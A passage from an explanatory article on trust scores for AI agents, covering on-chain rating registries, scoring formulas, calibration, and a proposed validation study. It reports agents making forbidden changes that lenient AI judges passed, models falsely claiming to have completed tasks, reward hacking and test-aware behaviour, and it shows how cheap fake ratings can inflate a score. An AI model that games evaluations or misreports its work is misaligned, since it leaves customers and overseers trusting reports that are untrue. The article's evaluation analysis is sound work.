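That explanation doesn't fit the earlier data. In May, no agent had more than 1,552 ratings, so no single agent could have dominated the 122,798 ratings on Base. Counting agents instead of ratings doesn't lower the earlier figure either, since 96.2 per cent of rated agents had at least one flagged rating. The two filters probably define a suspicious group differently.

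The totals don't fit together either. Xiong and colleagues found 28,592 rated agents in May, but TrustAgent found 27,615 in July, even though nobody can delete a rating and so the number can't fall. Without its most-rated agent, TrustAgent's count is 93,200 ratings, compared with about 121,000 in May. At least one of the two counts must be incomplete or cover something different. Outsiders can notice such a conflict because the record is public, but somebody has to recount the ratings to resolve it.

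Other studies have found the same broad pattern. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found that a few wallets accounted for much of the ownership and feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* concludes that the standard has made activity visible but hasn't yet produced a self-sustaining network of trust among agents.

### Services that turn the ratings into scores

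Several companies and small projects now do the scoring that the standard leaves to others. QuickNode, another blockchain infrastructure company, publishes its whole method in QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*. On a network without a Validation Registry, the score is

0.5882 × average rating + 0.2353 × reviewer diversity + 0.1765 × reliability

Each part runs from 0 to 100. The average includes only ratings between 0 and 100 with an approved tag, such as "quality" or "uptime". Reviewer diversity is the number of different reviewers divided by the number of ratings, and reliability is the share of ratings that reviewers haven't revoked.

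Two further rules target fake ratings. If one agent has more than 30 per cent of the ratings under a tag, QuickNode ignores that agent's ratings for the tag. If an agent has at least 20 ratings that are almost identical, QuickNode divides their average by four.

The table applies the formula to invented agents, assuming their ratings have approved tags and no agent exceeds the 30 per cent limit.

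| Agent | Average used | Reviewer diversity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 varied ratings averaging 90, from ten regular customers | 90 | 25 | 100 | 76 |
| 19 fake ratings of 100, from 19 new wallets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 fake ratings of 100, from 20 new wallets | 25 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 20 genuine ratings of 0, from 20 customers | 0 | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| No ratings | – | – | – | 0 |

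The diversity measure detects a reviewer who files many ratings from one wallet, but it rewards an attacker who opens a new wallet for each rating. On Base, the perfect score in the second row would cost about five cents in rating fees. An attacker who filed more than 19 ratings could avoid the penalty by varying them between 96 and 100. Honest agents with loyal customers lose points, and an agent that has failed every customer scores 41.

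QuickNode's guide to the registry says the company also penalizes wallets with little history, which would make the attack harder. The published formula contains no such penalty. QuickNode advises users to ignore the score of any agent with fewer than five ratings or completed validations, but an agent with 19 fake ratings would pass that test. QuickNode also mentions a "lookback window" without giving its length, and the formula doesn't give recent ratings more weight.

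TrustAgent gives wallets with the same first funder a single vote, so 200 such wallets count as one reviewer. This addresses the problem more directly, although an exchange's customers could also share one vote. TrustAgent also calculates a separate average for each tag, and gives no average when reviewers seem to be using different scales. If it can't evaluate an agent, it reports insufficient data instead of a low score.

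Pfand8004 uses a version of EigenTrust that counts payments as well as ratings, so its resistance to fakes depends partly on which participants it trusts in advance.

RNWY is developing a tool that would let an agent disown suspicious reviews so that they no longer affect its score. This could help agents that receive unwanted ratings, but an agent could also use it to disown honest complaints unless someone else decides which reviews are suspicious.

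RNWY also appears to store its own trust scores as on-chain reviews. Sentinel8004, a small project that scores every registered agent on the Celo network, writes its results to the blockchain too. A service that averages everything in the registry could treat another service's score as a customer's report. If that score came partly from older ratings, those ratings would count twice.

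## Whether a trust score measures trustworthiness

A score can be wrong even when every rating behind it comes from a real customer. Birch's score of 0.90 is useful to the furniture importer only if it meets several separate conditions.

| Question | Technical name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Do witnesses reach the same verdict on the same job? | Reliability | Have several witnesses judge the same jobs independently |
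| Do the verdicts concern the quality that matters to the customer? | Construct validity | Compare them with a careful, independent check of that quality |
| Does the score help to predict the next job? | Predictive validity | Calculate the score before a job and compare it with the result |
| Does 0.90 mean that nine jobs in ten go well? | Calibration | Count the successes in many jobs by agents that score about 0.90 |

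A trust score can be reliable and rank agents in the right order but still be badly calibrated, like a bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many.

### Agreement between witnesses

The share of verdicts on which two witnesses agree is a misleading measure, because witnesses who approve nearly everything will mostly agree by chance. Suppose two AI judges check the same 100 jobs, each approves 90, and they agree on 86. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes that part:

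κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic for agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed judges who answer yes or no. For ratings between 0 and 1, Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing ratings and counts ratings of 0.8 and 0.9 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 0.1 and 0.9. Caban proposes conventional minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy an agent.

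Ordinary records can't supply either statistic for Birch, because most of its jobs have only one customer. A scoring service would have to arrange a second witness for a sample of jobs. Both witnesses must see the same piece of work, because witnesses who see different runs of a task may disagree even though both are right. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 tasks, five times each. Depending on the model, 18 to 46 per cent of tasks received scores in more than one band across the five runs.

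Agreement also doesn't rule out a shared or repeated mistake. Caban gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

### A consistent judge that misses forbidden actions

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested how wrong a consistent AI judge can be. Im gave two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. Each model did every task three times under each of four levels of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

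Im scored every episode in four ways.

- The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database with the correct one.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and passes or fails the agent.
- The same judge also reads the company's policy.
- A simple program, the boundary check, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It doesn't look at what the change was.

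Two people also labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing these verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

The AI judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2 per cent of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the built-in scoring failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

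This judge passed about 96 per cent of all episodes, whereas the built-in scoring passed 53 per cent, and the human labels imply that the agents handled about 57 per cent of tasks correctly. A Beta trust score that relied on the judge would therefore settle near 0.96, with a confidence close to 1.

Some of the errors were serious. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Human labelers confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this. Im also tried stronger judges, and the table shows selected results for judges that read the full conversations.

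| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Built-in scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The policy document made the strongest judge stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. So an agent's score could rise or fall sharply because a service changed its judge's instructions.

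The boundary check's perfect result on forbidden changes is partly due to how they were defined. Im counted a change as forbidden if the people objected to the agent's decision and the task called for no change, and the program tests the second condition directly. The check missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people found the decision wrong. In most of these, a change was due but the agent made it incorrectly or at the wrong time. Someone must also specify beforehand which requests call for a change, which may be what a customer is using an invoice agent to decide.

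Policy compliance was even harder to judge. After meeting to clarify the criteria, the two people agreed on 74 per cent of episodes, with a kappa of only 0.31. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched their final labels 68.8 per cent of the time, and none of the four main evaluators did better. There would be no dependable standard for checking a "follows company policy" score until somebody defined compliance more precisely.

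The study is limited because Im and a colleague did the labelling, all the judges came from one company, and there were only 11 forbidden changes. But it found a flaw that could affect any judge that reads excerpts, as Cairn's does. One safeguard used a model that received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected a valid order change because the order's status appeared at character 950.

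### Errors that build up in stages

The judge is only one place where a measurement can go wrong. Caban describes three stages of a typical agent evaluation: choosing the tasks, simulating the users, and judging the results. Each stage gets a validity between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed their product:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the valid information, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42 per cent remains. Caban cites evidence of losses at the early stages. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in an older version of tau2-bench, and agents' success rates on its retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Caban found no usable figure for the judging stage in any of the five benchmark configurations examined, so the total loss is unknown for all of them.

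Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it seems wise not to read the product as a percentage. The three terms measure different things, and errors can offset each other, as when a lenient judge marks unusually hard tasks. The formula is more useful as a reminder that a good judge can't correct for a bad sample. If Birch takes only easy jobs and dissatisfied customers stay silent, the score will be misleading even if the judge assesses every remaining report perfectly.

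### Cairn with and without known answers

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn both where they knew which agents were trustworthy and on Moltbook, where nobody had established this. On Moltbook, the judge's ratings had almost no relation to popularity. The median "karma" was 117 among low-rated agents and 116 among high-rated ones.

Chard and colleagues take the scores' lack of relation to karma as a sign that the judge detects something other than popularity. It may, but random numbers would also be unrelated to karma. Construct validity requires the scores to agree with another measure that they should agree with. The detailed marks give a little support. Low-rated agents averaged 0.73 for good faith and only 0.23 for reasoning, which suggests that the judge can tell weak comments from malicious ones. But the same judge gave those marks after reading the same text. A stronger test would be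 to give the agents tasks with known answers and check whether the low-rated ones do worse.

Chard and colleagues knew each simulated agent's true success rate, and the scores' average error was only 0.017. They conclude that the score estimates how often an agent succeeds, as well as ranking agents. This holds under the simulation's favourable conditions, in which honest witnesses always know whether an answer is right and reports are plentiful. With the simulation's constant, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time needs the weight of about 120 fresh reports before its expected score comes within 0.017 of its true success rate. With a three-day half-life, that weight requires about 28 reports a day.

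Under Cairn's normal settings, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but receives one report a day keeps a trust score of about 0.66, because its effective evidence is limited. The simulation therefore supports the arithmetic only for busy agents with accurate witnesses. Neither the simulation nor the Moltbook study connects real reports to real outcomes.

### What a score of 0.90 should mean

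To test calibration, a service groups jobs by the agent's score beforehand and compares each group's average score with its success rate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives formulas for agents' confidence in their own answers, and they work equally well for trust scores:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of jobs in the group) × |average score − success rate|

Suppose agents with a score of 0.90 do 100 jobs and succeed at 80, while agents with a score of 0.60 do another 100 and succeed at 60. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

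A service could get a perfect result on this measure by giving every agent a score of 0.70, the overall success rate, but those scores would not help anyone choose between agents. Discrimination measures how well scores separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.62, not far above the 0.50 that would result from giving every agent the same score.

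The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (trust score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The trust scores in the example have a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.210 for giving every agent a constant 0.70. They improve very little on the constant, even though the group at 0.90 did perform better.

Poor calibration matters less to some customers than to others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a score that ranks well but is badly calibrated can still be used to choose which half of the work to send to human reviewers. Such a score is also enough for the importer to choose between Birch and Elm, but an importer deciding whether a one-in-ten risk is acceptable needs an accurate number.

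A service can correct poor calibration by adjusting its scores, for example by changing 0.90 to 0.80 after seeing the results above. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that learns such corrections for each agent and field of work. Where correct answers are unavailable, the system calibrates scores against an AI judge's marks, which would help little if the judge were as lenient as Im's.

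Calibration can also fail for the agents that customers choose. Suppose ten agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time and each has twenty accurate reports. By luck alone, the best record will average about 93 per cent, so a customer who picks the leader will usually get worse results than its record suggests. Manipulation can make this worse. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that, on Ethereum, 81 per cent of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had received suspicious ratings, the highest share of any group. A test of prediction should therefore report results for the top-ranked agents separately.

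### Ruling out rare failures

Everyday success rates are fairly easy to measure, but the importer may care most about a rare disaster, such as an agent that cancels a valid $50,000 payment. If each job has a failure rate ε, the chance that N independent jobs all go well is (1 − ε)^N. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95 per cent confidence, N must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

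N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 clean jobs, which matches Kaur's (2026) calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table also shows, for each of two half-lives, how many clean reports a day are needed to maintain that much effective evidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reports needed | Per day, three-day half-life | Per day, ninety-day half-life |
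|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 59 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 69 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 700 | 23 |

With one report a day and no decay, an agent would need more than eight years to collect 2,995 reports. With a three-day half-life, only the busiest agents could support the claim. A service could keep a separate, undecayed count of clean jobs for each declared model version, but a high count would be weak evidence about the current model if the operator had secretly changed it.

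Shorter clean records are easy to overrate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a product that by default stops asking for a person's approval of many kinds of action after ten clean runs, and criticises that threshold as too low. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. For the next run, the Beta mean gives a chance of failure of 1/12, or about 8 per cent, but the record is too short to distinguish a very good agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation in which an event with a true probability of 1 in 70 never occurred in 256 trials.

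The figure of 2,995 is also a minimum because it assumes that jobs are independent and that witnesses notice every failure. If jobs come in batches of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, Kaur's correction raises the requirement to about 5,700.

Missed failures matter even more. If witnesses notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the formula becomes

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *d*ε)

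GPT-5.6 Sol caught 5 of Im's 11 forbidden changes when it had no policy to read. At that detection rate, the importer would need about 6,600 clean reports. In Im's main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini caught none, and no number of clean reports from such a witness would be enough. A service should therefore measure *d* by planting known failures and counting how many its witnesses report.

Even a well-supported failure limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to a single job, so an agent that fails at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 jobs. The confidence level also applies to one agent at a time. If 100 agents all failed at exactly the limit, about five would pass the test.

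### Why harmless work says little about dangerous work

Even thousands of clean reports help a customer only if the jobs they cover resemble the customer's. Without safeguards, Im's agents made forbidden changes in 19.3 per cent of airline episodes but only 0.8 per cent of retail ones. At the retail rate, an agent has a 72 per cent chance of finishing forty jobs without a forbidden change. A customer who saw that record might hire it for airline work, where it would make forbidden changes in about one episode in five.

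The agents were the same in both settings, but many airline customers asked for something the agent should have refused, and few retail customers did. A record of easy requests can't show whether an agent will refuse a bad one. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of tasks places no upper limit on failures in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, three thousand correct currency conversions don't show whether an agent would steal, because it had no chance to steal in any of them.

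Supervision creates a similar gap. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that if a person approves every action in a clean record, the record is partly evidence about the reviewer. The record doesn't show how often the agent would fail without review, which the customer needs to know before removing the reviewer. In the product the paper describes, a clean record never unlocks certain actions, including destructive commands and access to passwords. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

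### Working for the score

A score can be valid when a service introduces it and become less valid as operators learn what raises it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is that an agent may shift effort from qualities the evaluation ignores to those it measures. If judges notice speed and tidy formatting but not missed duplicates, Birch's operator earns a better score by improving the formatting. The service can respond by measuring more qualities.

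A capable agent may also produce work that is harder to assess, such as a 400-page report on a simple set of invoices. The paper conjectures that the agent may be able to increase this difficulty faster than the service can improve its checks.

Some agents already get credit that their work doesn't support. Sediqin and colleagues found that every model they tested had passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer, and falsely claimed to have completed some tasks. These results show that a witness who checks only the final answer may approve work that the agent never did, though they don't prove that the models were aiming for the score.

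### Measuring deviation from habit

Pelto's protocol avoids some of these problems by measuring only departures from an agent's own habits, without defining good or bad behaviour. Even a switch to a better model might therefore lower the score.

The draft's term for the lack of a tested baseline is "calibration gap". A service with this gap must disclose it and may not use its scores as the only grounds for revoking an agent or denying it service. This rule is sensible, but it conflicts with the draft's automatic quarantine of agents with low scores, because a service without a baseline would be excluding agents based on scores it admits it hasn't validated.

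To test whether a trust score measures trustworthiness, a service would need records of agents that later caused harm and of similar agents that didn't. It could then check whether unusual behaviour came before the harm often enough to justify the false alarms.

### A study that could test a trust score

A marketplace could answer most of these questions in six months. Suppose sixty agents check invoices for its customers, and the marketplace wants to know whether a decaying trust score is better than something simpler.

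1. Before collecting any data, the marketplace publishes its definition of a good job, its scoring formulas and its success criteria. For instance, a good job might find at least 95 per cent of the duplicates and cancel no valid payment. It also fixes the half-lives it will compare, such as three days, thirty days, ninety days and no decay. Kaur recommends this kind of advance registration because it prevents people from changing the question after seeing the results.
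2. It assigns a tenth of the jobs at random, so that agents with low scores continue to produce evidence.
3. It collects reports from customers, from an AI judge that reads the full record, and from a program that checks every payment cancellation against fixed rules. It calculates a separate score from each source.
4. Human auditors who can't see the scores re-examine a random sample of jobs, including jobs that nobody complained about. Two auditors check some of the same jobs, so the marketplace can measure their agreement.
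5. For each audited job, a program calculates the agent's score from the reports that had arrived before the job began. It compares that score with the audit result.
6. With their operators' consent, ten agents switch to weaker models on dates that the witnesses and auditors don't know. This shows whether faster decay detects a real change.
7. In a copy of the payment system where no money moves, some test jobs include a request that the agent should refuse. These jobs test the agents' conduct when the stakes appear high and show how many violations each type of witness misses.

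The marketplace would use the first four months to choose the best half-life and make any calibration corrections. It would then test the resulting score on the last two months, which it had not used for those choices.

About 400 audits are enough to estimate a success rate near 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points. Covering five score bands would therefore take about 2,000 audits in those last two months, and somewhat more because jobs by the same agent resemble one another. At fifteen minutes each, 2,000 audits would take 500 hours. Even if auditors found no serious failures, the study could rule out only serious-failure rates above about 1 in 670 for the agents as a group.

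The main baseline for the trust score would be each agent's success rate over its last twenty reports. Both would use the same reports, and the marketplace would compare their Brier scores on the audited jobs. It should estimate the uncertainty in the difference by resampling whole agents, because treating each job as independent would make a small difference look more certain than it is.

If scores based on customer reports predict later customer reports but not audit results, they mainly measure how customers rate agents. If the payment check predicts audit results better than the AI judge does, the payment check's reports should be given more weight. If decaying scores don't beat the plain success rate by the margin set in advance at any half-life, the marketplace should publish the plain rate and the number of jobs it is based on.
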